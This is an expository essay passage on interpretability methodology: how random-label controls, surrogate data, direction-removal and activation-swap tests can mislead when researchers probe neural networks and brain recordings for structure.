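Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units improved accuracy by 0.1 points on the real labels and by more than 21 points on the random ones. The larger probes could therefore have memorised most of the real tags too, although they may have found a general rule instead. The extra 0.1 points are poor evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech in a form that only a larger probe can decode.

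Shrinking the probe's hidden layer to 10 units made memorising harder but barely reduced accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it reduced the selectivity of the probe with two hidden layers from 4.2 to 3.4.

Ranking layers by selectivity can also reverse their ranking by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because that layer makes it easier to tell which word is present.

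### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that researchers should prefer a weaker probe. They define the goal of probing as measuring the information that the activations R carry about a property T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property T before seeing the activations R, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty after seeing them. A probe's average prediction error, measured in bits, can't be lower than H(T | R), so the probe with the lowest error gives the best estimate, however complicated it is. If a property has 1 bit of uncertainty and a probe's error is 0.4 bits, the activations carry at least 0.6 bits of information about the property. If a larger probe gets the error down to 0.1 bits on new data, they carry at least 0.9 bits.

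Pimentel and colleagues argue that, on this view, asking whether the activations encode the property or the probe has learned the task poses a false dichotomy, because a probe can't predict the property of new examples from activations that carry no information about it.

The argument is correct for this definition of probing, but the same paper proves that if a network gives different activations to every word in every sentence, those activations carry exactly as much information about the property as the original sentence does. A network with random weights will almost always give different activations to different sentences too. By this measure, an untrained network therefore carries as much information about grammar as a trained one, so the measure can't detect learning.

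Training can change how easily a simple model can extract the information. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that this ease of extraction needs a more formal definition. Until there is one, limiting the probe is a reasonable if somewhat arbitrary way to study it.

Their own alternative to random labels is a control function, which discards part of what the activations carry. For example, it can reduce a word's activations to the identity of the word, without its context. The quantity of interest is the gain:

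gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

Here c is the control function. Pimentel and colleagues estimated the gain for BERT in eleven languages. For parts of speech, BERT did better than the control in only five, because most words have the same part of speech wherever they occur. For the grammatical relation between two words, BERT did better in every language, but by at most 12%.

The gain directly measures what the context adds to the word. Selectivity, a less direct measure, is how much better the probe does on the real labels than on labels it can only memorise.

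### Random-label accuracy also depends on the network

Selectivity is easiest to interpret if accuracy on random labels depends only on the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested whether it does. They trained probes on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and on a copy with all its weights reset at random. They also tried a method with no separate probe, in which trained artificial tokens placed before the sentence make GPT-2 itself output the tag.

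| Network | Method | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Artificial tokens | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 |
| Trained | Probe with hidden layers | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 |
| Trained | Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 |
| Random | Artificial tokens | 13.1 | 7.7 | 5.5 |
| Random | Probe with hidden layers | 47.9 | 45.7 | 2.2 |
| Random | Linear probe | 38.8 | 35.8 | 3.1 |

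Random-label accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe. With the larger probe, it was 69.6% on the trained network and 45.7% on the untrained one; with the linear probe, it was 48.8% and 35.8%. The probe has to identify a word before it can output the tag it memorised, and the trained network apparently makes words easier to identify.

The two networks also lead to opposite conclusions about the artificial tokens. On the trained network, the tokens have the lowest selectivity of the three methods, which suggests that they memorise the most. On the random network, they barely beat always choosing the most common tag (12.6%), which suggests that they learn the least by themselves. Li and colleagues have no settled explanation, but suspect that the tokens work by steering computations that only a trained network has.

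Selectivity is still useful for choosing between probes on the same activations, as Hewitt and Liang did. Comparing it across networks is riskier, because a network can score lower just by making words easier to identify.

In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) found cases in which this effect pushes selectivity below zero. They trained linear probes for 12 properties at 19 points in the training of two Pythia language models. Two of the properties concern how words attach to each other. In "the old dog barked", "old" attaches to "dog" and "dog" attaches to "barked". Dependency length is the distance and direction from a word to the one it attaches to. Dependency depth is the number of attachments between a word and the top of the sentence, here "barked", so "old" has a depth of 2.

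For both properties, selectivity was negative throughout training in both models, though it rose steadily. The random label depends only on which word is present, which is easy to read from the activations, while the real label depends on the rest of the sentence, since "dog" can be near the top of one sentence and deep inside another. Negative selectivity here means that context is harder to read than word identity, not that the models lack information about context.

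Selectivity can also be misleadingly high. Five of the properties were statistics of words and short sequences, such as how common they are. Wang and colleagues kept sequences in the test data out of the probe's training data, so memorising random labels couldn't help. The random-label probes did worse than always guessing the average, which gives a negative R². Selectivity is the real probe's score minus the random-label score, so it was higher than the real probe's score and sometimes higher than 1. For example, a real score of 0.9 and a random-label score of −0.2 would give a selectivity of 1.1.

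Reporting both scores avoids these misunderstandings. Measuring a suspected shortcut directly also helps. For subject-verb agreement, Wang and colleagues calculated how often the last word before the verb predicts whether the verb is singular or plural. Predictions from that word alone were right 84.7% of the time, compared with 66.9% for always guessing the more common answer and about 93% for the probe. These figures are easier to interpret than a single selectivity score.

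Random labels can correct measures other than accuracy. Wang and colleagues measured how strongly the language model's training signal acts along the directions a probe uses. When they trained the part-of-speech probes on less data, the peak of this measure grew to between 1.7 and 3.1 times its original value, though the language model hadn't changed. After they subtracted the same measure for random-label probes, the peak stayed between 0.98 and 1.14 times its original value.

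### Shuffling labels within a position

Assigning a random label to each word helps test whether a probe memorises words. If the suspected shortcut is something else, the labels have to be randomised in a different way.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, had to rule out position in the text as a confound. They asked two language models to solve problems step by step and saved the activations at each token of the solution. They then copied these activations, one token at a time, into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the activations "recovering" if the second run gave the right answer and "failed" if it didn't, and trained a linear probe to predict the label from the activations.

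Earlier work had found that activations from early in a solution recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore do fairly well by estimating how far along the solution a token is. Mehrafarin and Konstas used two kinds of random label to check this:

- All tokens at the same position get the same random label. A probe can predict it only by working out the position.
- The real labels at each position are shuffled among the questions. If 40 of 100 solutions recover the answer at the tenth token, 40 still do after the shuffle, but which 40 is random.

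The second version matches the shortcut more closely because it keeps the real success rate at every position. These scores are averages over 25 tasks. Each score is the chance that the probe ranks a recovering example above a failed one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Labels | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
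| Real labels shuffled within positions | 0.552 | 0.532 |

Position alone therefore contributes little to the probes' accuracy. Selectivity against the shuffled labels averaged 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen, and it was positive for all 50 probes. The smallest value was 0.042, on a task about judging causes, where the Qwen probe scored only 0.524.

However, the shuffle also mixes labels from easy questions with labels from hard ones, so it removes the link between labels and difficulty as well as the link between each activation and its own label. Suppose activations recover the answer 30% of the time on easy questions and 4% of the time on hard ones. A probe that only recognised easy questions would do well on the real labels and badly on the shuffled ones, so it would have high selectivity even though it couldn't tell a recovering token from a failed one in the same solution. Scoring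 the probe separately within each question would rule this out. Testing it on new questions, as Mehrafarin and Konstas did, doesn't, because difficulty may be recognisable in new questions too.

### Surrogates for a whole recording

Surrogate data apply the same idea to the activations. Neuroscientists have developed this method furthest, because they can't retrain a brain on a control task or reset its connections. *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles* treats a recording as a three-way array of neurons, conditions and times. With 100 neurons, 20 kinds of arm movement and 60 moments, the array would hold 120,000 numbers. A neural network's activations can be arranged the same way, with units in place of neurons and inputs in place of conditions.

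A well-known claim is that activity in the motor cortex rotates while a monkey reaches for something. If researchers reduce the activity to two suitable dimensions and plot it over time, it traces loops. But some loops may appear only because neurons' activity changes smoothly and many neurons behave alike.

In 2017, Elsayed and Cunningham published a test for this in *Structure in neural population recordings: an expected byproduct of simpler phenomena?* As Keji Li explains in *In search of real dynamical behavior of neural circuits*, an editorial on the paper, they defined the simpler features on three levels: how single neurons respond to different conditions, how activity is correlated over time, and how it is correlated across neurons. Their surrogates keep the means of the recording and its covariances along each of the three sides of the array. For time, the covariance of two moments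 is

C(t, t′) = average over neurons n and conditions c of x(n, t, c) · x(n, t′, c)

where x is the activity after subtracting the means. The covariances between neurons and between conditions work in the same way. The surrogates match all of these on average and are otherwise as random as possible. Researchers create many surrogates, measure the rotation in each and check whether the real recording has more.

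A small invented example shows what such a test can detect. Two neurons go through one full cycle in each of four conditions, which differ only in their starting angle φ. In dataset A, the neurons' activities are cos(ωt + φ) and sin(ωt + φ). In dataset B, they are cos(ωt − φ) and sin(ωt + φ). Plotting the second neuron against the first gives a circle in every case:

| Starting angle | Dataset A turns | Dataset B turns |
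|---|---|---|
| 0° | counterclockwise | counterclockwise |
| 90° | counterclockwise | clockwise |
| 180° | counterclockwise | counterclockwise |
| 270° | counterclockwise | clockwise |

Both datasets have the same means and the same covariances across times, neurons and conditions. In dataset A, a single linear rule predicts from the neurons' current activity how it will change next, and explains 100% of the change. In dataset B, the best such rule explains none of it, because half the conditions turn in the opposite direction to the other half. The means and covariances can therefore explain the loops, but not why the loops in dataset A all turn in the same direction.

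Elsayed and Cunningham found that the rotation in motor cortex was stronger than in surrogates that kept all three kinds of feature. This is good evidence that the rotation isn't a byproduct of those features, but it could still be a byproduct of something the surrogates don't keep. In dataset A, for example, the second neuron does exactly what the first did a quarter of a cycle earlier. The same rotation would appear if one neuron passed a signal to the other with a fixed delay, or if both received a common signal at different times. A fixed delay is also a simple feature, but covariances along the three separate sides don't capture it.

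The surrogates can't be used to test the properties they preserve. *Tensor Analysis* reports that recordings from the primary visual cortex need relatively few patterns to describe the differences between neurons, while recordings from the motor cortex need relatively few to describe the differences between conditions. In idealised linear models, the visual cortex result is typical of activity that reflects outside signals, and the motor cortex result is typical of activity that drives itself. Covariances largely determine how many patterns are needed for neurons and for conditions, so surrogates with matching covariances would show nearly the same contrast, but this wouldn't make the contrast meaningless.

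Researchers can compare surrogates that preserve different features of the data. *Neural Population Dynamics Underlying Expected Value Computation* uses two shuffles to study how neurons combine the probability of a reward with its size. A full shuffle destroyed all the structure. A partial shuffle, which preserved how the activity changed over time but assigned it to probabilities and sizes at random, occasionally left some subtle structure. The researchers couldn't have learned from the full shuffle alone that the way activity changes over time can produce such structure.

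### Two unrelated curves

Full shuffles are especially misleading when the data are smooth. Take two sine waves, each completing one cycle over 100 time points, with starting points chosen independently at random. Knowing where one wave starts is no help in predicting where the other does. Still, their correlation is

r = cos(difference between their starting angles)

so it is above 0.5 or below −0.5 in two thirds of all pairs.

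Suppose a researcher tests a correlation of 0.5 by shuffling the time points of one wave. Correlations between a wave and a shuffled wave have a standard deviation of 1/√99, or about 0.1, so a correlation of 0.5 is about five standard deviations from zero (Z = 5) and appears highly significant. But at the usual 5% threshold, about 87% of unrelated pairs would also count as significant under the shuffle test.

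The test goes wrong because it treats the 100 time points as independent evidence, when each wave has only one random quantity, its starting point. A better test shifts one wave by a random amount and moves whatever runs off the end back to the beginning, which keeps the wave smooth. Two thirds of these shifts give a correlation at least as strong as 0.5, so the result is no longer surprising.

*PhysSAE* documents the same problem in neural networks that take a place x and a time t and output the solution u of a physical equation at that point. The paper uses probes and sparse autoencoders to look for physical quantities, such as the slope of the solution, in the networks' activations. When the researchers compared each quantity with versions of it shuffled across places and times, every quantity passed the test with Z above 5. With the 4,000 points they evaluated, the correlation between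 a feature and a shuffled quantity has a standard deviation of about 0.016, so a correlation of only 0.08 would give Z = 5.

They decided that the shuffle wasn't a useful test because any network of this kind computes many smooth functions of x and t. The trained network has to be compared with other networks that also do this. For each equation, they used five untrained networks and 15 trained on other equations, and counted a quantity as found only if the trained network scored above the 95th percentile of these 20 networks' scores.

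Of 25 quantities, 16 passed with a linear probe and 13 with the best single feature of a sparse autoencoder. About one would pass by chance. The clearest case was Burgers' equation, in which a wave steepens into a shock. A probe explained 85% of the variance in the steepness of the solution, while the 95th percentile across the other networks was 42.5%.

A network may still have learned a quantity that fails this test. The network trained on the heat equation solved it with an error of 0.1%, but untrained networks and those trained on other equations matched its sparse autoencoder features on all three quantities. The solution is a smooth bump, and almost any network has activations that resemble one.

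Quantities can also pass when the network has failed to solve the equation. For a fast-moving wave, all four passed with autoencoder features, although the network's error was 98%. The best match was with x − 30t. Since x runs only from −1 to 1 while 30t runs from 0 to 30, a feature that tracked only time would have a correlation of 0.998 with x − 30t.

The strongest evidence in *PhysSAE* comes from quantities that a network needs for its own equation but not for others. Burgers' equation is

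uₜ + u·uₓ = ν·uₓₓ

where the subscripts stand for rates of change in time and space. The term u·uₓ steepens the wave, and ν·uₓₓ smooths it out. During training, the network has to make the terms balance. After exploring these terms in their first networks, the researchers wrote down five predictions and then trained networks on three new equations. All five predictions held. For Burgers' equation with a new starting shape, a probe explained 99.1% of the variance in the smoothing term, compared with a 95th percentile of 14.9% in 23 other networks. As predicted, the size of the solution, which any network can represent, did not stand out.

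The researchers also checked whether the terms could be worked out from the network's output. A simple formula using only the place, the time and the output explained 81% to 96% of the variance in the steepening terms, so the probe's success on those terms is weaker evidence. The formula explained only 36% to 70% of the variance in the smoothing terms, but it had fewer adjustable numbers than the probe.

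### Waves from smooth noise

Smoothness can also create patterns that weren't in any of the original curves. This usually happens when the curves are analysed with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on a paper by Shinn, warn that such methods optimise a particular statistic of the data, which doesn't always agree with the most intuitive explanation.

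Suppose 1,000 units each follow an independent, smooth random curve over 100 time points. PCA finds the time courses that account for the most variance across units, which are the eigenvectors of a 100-by-100 table of covariances between time points. If the covariance depends only on how far apart two points are, the table is like the one for the months of the year, except at the ends, and its eigenvectors are again close to sine and cosine waves. The slowest waves account for the most variance because the curves are smooth. PCA therefore returns slow oscillations that no unit produced and that the units don't share.

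Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved a similar result for random walks, in which every step is in a random direction. For a long walk in many dimensions, most of the variance lies in the first few components. The exact shares follow from the covariances of the walk:

share of component k = 6 / (π²k²)

This gives 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. If t runs from 0 at the start of the walk to 1 at the end, component k follows the curve cos(πkt). Plotting the second component against the first gives a smooth arch, because cos(2πt) = 2cos²(πt) − 1. The walk's steps are random, but the plot looks like a path that goes out and returns by a different route.

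Researchers often plot a network's weights in this way to visualise training. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared their results with the training of two image classifiers, one of them the large network ResNet-50. The variance was divided among the components in a similar way to that of a random walk with a steady drift in one direction. A smooth curve in such a plot is therefore not evidence that training followed a special route.

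Shuffling the time points would make things worse. In the example with 1,000 units, shuffling each unit separately would leave no component with more than about 2% of the variance, so a first component with 61% would look extraordinary. Surrogates that keep the covariances over time would reproduce the waves and give the right answer.

Another check is to change the length of the recording. The waves that PCA creates get longer as the recording does, so the first component of a random walk covers half a cycle whether the walk lasts a minute or an hour. A real oscillation with a period of one second keeps that period in a longer recording.

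### Swapping charts instead of shuffling cells

Wei's correlation between the grid and the CKY chart also needs a carefully chosen control. A better control would leave the grid intact and compare it with the chart of a different string of the same length. Shuffling the grid's cells would be the wrong test because it would also destroy the smooth column pattern, so a fixed set of stripes could pass.

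Swapping the charts is informative only for expressions with brackets, because flat expressions of the same length all have their E's in the same cells. For example, (id) + id and id + (id) contain the same five tokens, but their charts share only one of their four E's, the one for the whole string. A grid that recorded its own chart perfectly would have a correlation of 1 with that chart and −0.02 with the other. A fixed template would have the same average correlation whether or not the charts were swapped.

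The swap would not rule out the two-token shortcut, in which a cell switches on if its stretch starts and ends with id. On (id) + id, that rule correlates at 0.45 with the right chart and −0.30 with the wrong one, because the tokens move with the structure.

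## Whether the network uses the pattern

A network can learn an orderly pattern without using it to produce its output. The lower triangle of Wei's grid seems to be an example. It settles into a mirror image of the upper triangle, so the two should have about the same variance. But when Wei stopped every cell in the lower triangle from updating, the network still classified all the test strings correctly.

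Measuring the activations more carefully wouldn't have revealed this, because the two halves look alike. To find out whether a network uses a pattern, a researcher has to intervene by changing some activations and watching what happens to the output.

### Disturbing Wei's grid

Wei disturbed the arithmetic network in several ways while it was running:

| Intervention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Add random noise to the grid once | 100% |
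| Reset every cell to zero once | 100% |
| Shuffle the cells once | 100% |
| Shuffle the cells at every update | 54.0% |
| Freeze a random 30% of the cells | 98.7% |
| Freeze a random 50% | 92.3% |
| Freeze a random 70% | 84.7% |
| Freeze a random 90% | 60.3% |
| Freeze the diagonal | 92.7% |
| Freeze the lower triangle | 100% |
| Freeze the upper triangle | 85.3% |

Shuffling moves the cells' activations to random positions on the grid. The percentages are consistent with a test of 300 strings. If so, differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

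Wei takes the recovery from noise and resets as evidence that the pattern repairs itself. The resets are weak evidence for this because every run begins with a grid of zeros, so a reset just starts the run again. The latest reset came at the tenth update, and the network could keep running until at least the fiftieth.

Noise and single shuffles are more informative, because they put the grid in a state it wouldn't normally reach. From there it could have settled on a wrong answer, but it never did. This is evidence that the grid reliably returns to the right answer, but not that the answer depends on the pattern. The a\*b\* network, whose grid is nearly flat, might recover just as well.

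### Shuffling at every update

Shuffling the cells at every update reduced accuracy to 54.0%, which is hardly better than guessing, and on 76% of the strings the grid failed to settle. Wei concludes that the pattern's function depends on its spatial organisation. The result does show that the corner cell, which gives the answer, depends on where activations are in the grid.

However, almost any network that passes information from cell to cell in a fixed order would fail this test. For example, a grid that computes parity by passing a running value along each row would fail because each cell would receive its value from a random place. Parity has no hierarchy, so we could not infer anything about hierarchy from this failure.

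The same shuffle should therefore be run on the regular-language networks. If the a\*b\* network also collapses, the result for arithmetic has no special connection to syntax.

The a\*b\* network might still work after shuffling for a reason unrelated to hierarchy, though. It only has to detect a b right before an a and pass that signal from cell to cell until it reaches the corner. Shuffling would scatter the signal but not stop it. Parity would be a better control because each step of the calculation has to use the result of the right earlier step.

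### Freezing the chart

The network still got 85.3% of the strings right with the whole upper triangle, the part that lines up with the CKY chart, frozen. Guessing would score 50%, so the network kept about 70% of its advantage over guessing, and much of its accuracy doesn't seem to depend on the chart.

The grid's layout suggests where the remaining accuracy comes from. The corner cell is in the upper triangle, and if Wei had frozen it at its starting value, the network would have given every string the same answer. So Wei either left the corner cell unfrozen or froze the triangle after some updates, but the paper doesn't specify which.

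If the corner stayed free and the rest of the upper triangle stayed at zero, the corner could draw on only the first three and last three tokens, because information from any other token would have to pass through cells held at zero. Six tokens are enough to cover the whole of a short string and to reject most random strings of any length. Of the 125 possible three-token sequences, only 9 can begin a legal expression and only 9 can end one, so a random string of six or more tokens would pass both checks about once in 193 tries.

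If this explanation is right, then with the chart frozen, the network should catch most errors near the ends of a long string and miss errors that are only in the middle.

The other 14.7 points depend on the upper triangle. The triangle contains 54% of the cells in a twelve-token grid, and freezing it did more damage than freezing a random 50% of cells. But every route from the middle tokens to the corner ends in the upper triangle, so these cells would matter even if they only passed on a simple alarm.

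Wei calls 85% an empirical "heuristic floor", roughly the accuracy the network can reach with simple shortcuts. But freezing a random 90% of the cells reduced accuracy to 60.3%, even though some of the chart was still running. With only a few cells active among many frozen ones, the corner may receive combinations of values that never occurred in training. Accuracy after a freeze is therefore only a rough guide to how much the frozen part normally contributes.

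Frozen cells can hold useful information even when freezing them lowers the score only slightly. Freezing a random 30% of the cells lowered the score by only 1.3 points, but the remaining cells may have held the same information.

### Removing one direction

The same problem arises in networks where the information is spread over many units. Researchers often train a linear probe to read some quantity from the activations, remove the direction that the probe uses, and check whether the network gets worse at its task. If h is the list of activations and w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the new activations are

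h′ = h − (h · w)w

Many researchers interpret a large loss of accuracy as evidence that the network needs the quantity, and no loss as evidence that it doesn't. Jiang argues that neither conclusion follows unless the removal actually gets rid of the quantity. A two-coordinate example shows why it may not. Suppose a network stores the same value y twice:

h = (y, y)

Suppose a layer stores the same value y in two coordinates, as (y, y), and a probe reads the first. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read y perfectly from the second coordinate. If the rest of the network uses the first coordinate, its accuracy collapses even though y is still there. Its accuracy doesn't change if it uses only the second coordinate, even though it depends on y.

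Jiang tested how often this occurs with five architectures: a transformer, two recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU), and Mamba and Mamba-2, which are newer designs that also carry a running state. Each network had four layers with 128 activations per position, and Jiang trained it four times on each of three tasks. At every position in a string, the network had to report one of the following:

- Whether the number of 1s so far was even or odd (parity).
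- The current order of three objects after a series of swaps and rotations (permutations).
- The current nesting depth of a Dyck-2 string, up to ten levels.

After removing one direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered activations. In 58 of the 60 runs, the new probe's score was within 0.02 of the original. For the transformer on brackets, both probes were 100% accurate, even though removing a single direction reduced the network's accuracy on this task by almost a third. Because the information was still available, that loss suggests the network relied on one particular copy of it.

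### Removing directions until probes fail

A stronger test repeats the removal:

1. Train a probe and remove its direction.
2. Train a new probe on what remains and remove its direction too.
3. Continue until no linear probe does better than guessing, or until 100 directions are gone.
4. Remove all of these directions while the network runs, and measure its accuracy.
5. Compare the loss with the loss from removing the same number of random directions.

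Step 5 is needed because removing many directions can damage a network whatever they contain. Jiang measures the loss relative to guessing:

relative loss = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − accuracy of guessing)

The table shows the range of average losses across the five architectures:

| Task | 32 probe directions | 32 random directions | All probe directions found | Equally many random ones |
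|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 37–98% | 0% | 46–97% | 0–2% |
| Permutations | 25–73% | under 1% | 85–98% | 0–4% |
| Dyck-2 depth | 56–83% | 1–28% | 70–93% | 31–64% |

On parity and permutations, the paper's main text gives losses of at most 4.9% for removing one direction, so the single-direction test would have made these quantities look almost irrelevant. (An appendix gives much larger single-direction losses on parity, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, and Jiang doesn't explain the difference.)

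The large losses from repeated removal on these two tasks provide little evidence about how the network found the answer. Except in some of the GRU runs, Jiang removed the directions from the last layer, which is followed only by a rescaling step and the output layer. The quantity removed was also the answer the network had to give, and removing the answer just before the output is bound to hurt performance, however the network found it.

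Information can remain in a network's activations even when every linear probe a researcher tries fails to find it. In one Mamba run on parity, after Jiang removed 23 directions, a new probe scored 51.4%, about the same as guessing, yet the network lost no accuracy. The network computed its correct answers from the altered activations, so they must still have contained the parity, perhaps in a nonlinear form or one too faint for the probe to detect.

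The bracket results are more informative because Jiang removed the directions from earlier layers, so later layers could compensate. For the transformer, removing 32 directions from the first layer reduced performance by 83%, compared with 4% for random directions. The comparison should stop at 32 directions. The procedure always reached its limit of 100 on this task, but removing 100 random directions out of 128 is also very damaging.

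The same test on larger pretrained models gave similar results for parity. Removing up to 256 of the 768 directions reduced performance by 71% in Pythia-160M and 89% in Mamba-130M, compared with 2% and 1% for random directions. Results varied widely between runs, and in most cases the procedure reached its limit before probe accuracy fell to chance.

### Controlling for variance

Removing a random direction may do no harm simply because the activations hardly vary along it. Jiang therefore drew 10,000 random directions for each probe and kept the 200 whose variance was closest to that of the probe's direction. Removing one of these never reduced performance by more than 0.4%. In the four cases Jiang describes in detail, removing the probe's direction did more damage than removing any of the 200, so the damage came from what the direction contained rather than from how much variance was removed.

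The random sets in the repeated removal have the same number of directions as the probes' sets, but they are not matched for variance. A random set of 32 directions out of 128 contains a quarter of the total variance on average, and the probes' directions may contain much more. Using random sets that each contain as much variance as the probes' sets would make this comparison stricter.

The opposite problem occurs when the probe's direction has very little variance. Researchers usually standardise activations before training a probe. To express the probe's direction in the original units, they divide each weight by that activation's standard deviation, which gives the most weight to activations that barely vary.

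Suppose the second copy of y is a hundred times smaller than the first, so h = (y, y/100). After standardising, the copies look the same, and a probe might weight them equally. In the original units, its weights are 1 and 100, so the direction points almost entirely along the second coordinate. Removing it leaves about

h′ = (0.9998y, −0.01y)

Almost nothing has changed, so the network's accuracy shouldn't change either, whether or not it needs y.

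Something like this happened in the pretrained Mamba model on parity. The probe's direction had no more variance than a typical random one. Removing it reduced performance by 0.02%, while repeated removal reduced it by 89%. Jiang disregards single-direction results when the probe's direction has less than three times the variance of a random one.

Choosing the layer where a probe works best can also be misleading. In the pretrained Mamba model trained on brackets, probes were most accurate in the last of 24 layers, at 99.0%. But removing a direction there reduced performance by less than 1%, while removing one four layers earlier reduced it by 46%.

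### The same strings with a different target

Jiang also ran a retrained control that changed only the network's target. All the networks received the same kind of Dyck-2 strings, but some had to report the nesting depth and others had to report the type of the most recent bracket still open, which is the top of the stack. Jiang then trained probes to read this bracket type from both groups. Jiang matched the test strings so that counting brackets or looking at the last four symbols would score exactly 50%.

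In the third of four layers, probes scored 96% on transformers trained to report the bracket type and 54% on those trained to report depth. For Mamba, the figures were 80% and 50%. The architecture and the strings alone therefore don't produce a record of the top of the stack that probes can read. In pretrained models, however, the difference disappeared when Jiang compared networks with equal task accuracy.

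This is a closer match than Wei's comparison between languages because the strings stay the same. A similar control for Wei's grid would keep the arithmetic strings and change only the question, for example by asking whether a string contains an even number of plus signs.

### Swapping activations

Removing information tests whether a network needs it, while swapping activations between two inputs tests whether the information has the effect that a researcher predicts. For example, the next word after "Ann and Ben were at the bar. Ben gave a mango to" should be "Ann". One simple algorithm would record whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and then choose the other person. If one of the network's activations stores this record, replacing it with the activation from a text where the first person named is the giver should change the answer to "Ben".

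The record is rarely in a single unit, so researchers train a mapping to look for it. The mapping φ turns the activations into new coordinates, and its inverse turns them back:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) with some coordinates taken from φ(h₂))

Here h comes from the original sentence and h₂ from the other one. The score is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Researchers train φ to make this score as high as possible, which creates the same problem as a powerful probe. A high score may come from the trained mapping rather than from what the network learned.

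*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that without limits on φ, this test can match a network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always give different activations and that, for each possible answer, every layer has some activations that can produce it. Under these assumptions, a flexible enough mapping can identify each input from its activations and substitute activations that produce the required answer. The paper calls this a form of extreme overfitting.

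They also showed that such mappings can be found in practice. In one task, a small network received four groups of numbers and had to output "true" if the first two groups matched and the last two matched, or if neither pair did. With the most flexible mapping, swaps succeeded more than 80% of the time in networks with random weights, compared with 50% for guessing.

The test on language models used sentences like the one about Ann and Ben. Swaps succeeded 100% of the time in Pythia models with random weights, at every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters, so a network that has learned nothing can get a perfect score on this test. After training, only the models with 160 million parameters or more could do the task.

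### Restricting the mapping

The obvious reply is to limit φ to linear mappings, as most researchers already do. The proof then no longer applies. In the 410-million-parameter model, scores with linear mappings rose roughly as the model learned the task, while an eight-layer nonlinear mapping scored almost perfectly throughout training. Restricting the mapping therefore restored much of the test's value as evidence. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that there was no known case of a pretrained large language model storing such a variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks do.

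Testing on new material also helps. The nonlinear mapping scored poorly on sentences containing names that were not in its training data, which suggests that it had memorised facts about particular names instead of finding a general record.

But linear mappings aren't completely safe either. Sutter and colleagues found that the linear score was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, then showed how a linear mapping can connect two unrelated directions. Suppose a network has one activation, g, that is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and another, n, that makes the next verb plural if it is positive. The network never uses g to choose the verb. Now define new coordinates:

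u = g

v = n − g

For "man", with a singular verb, g and n are both −1, so u = −1 and v = 0. Replacing u with its value for "woman", which is 1, and converting back gives n = v + u = 1, so the verb becomes plural. The mapping created this connection between gender and number, though the swap makes it look as if gender controls the verb's number.

The researchers trained nearly this kind of mapping on the language model Pythia-1B, and it made the subject's gender control whether the next verb was singular or plural. They found a more worrying case in Llama-3.1-8B, where the supposed variable was plausible, since a network adding two-digit numbers might record whether to carry a one. They couldn't find such a record with mappings that only rotated the activations, but swaps succeeded when they added a linear mapping of just two coordinates.

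Removing those two directions reduced the model's accuracy on addition only slightly, from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random directions left it at 99.1% on average. Jiang's objection to removing a few directions doesn't apply here, because the claim is about these two directions, not all the information about carrying in the model. Language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts, so the small loss doesn't prove that the directions are unused, but it is strong evidence that the model doesn't depend on them.

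A map of the activations also helped expose the false connections. When the researchers moved the activations in the two coordinates, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the direction that changed the output. The two directions could line up for real agreement between subject and verb.

### A swap on the grid

Wei's grid allows a swap that needs no trained mapping, because the comparison with the CKY chart already assigns a stretch of tokens to each cell. These two strings have seven tokens each:

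- (id + id) × id
- (id) + (id)

Both strings are legal, and neither nests brackets more than one level deep. In the first string, the first five tokens form an expression, "(id + id)", and the CKY algorithm can't parse the string without it. In the second, the first five tokens are "(id) + (", which is not an expression.

A researcher could run the network on the first string while holding the cell for these five tokens at the values it had on the second. The values must be held because the grid recovers from a single change. If the network uses this cell as the CKY algorithm would, it should reject the first string, even though both strings are legal.

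As a control, the researcher could hold the cell for the second through sixth tokens instead. Those tokens don't form an expression in either string, so this swap shouldn't change the answer. If the first swap regularly makes the network reject legal strings and the second doesn't, that would be good evidence that the network uses the pattern in the way the chart suggests.
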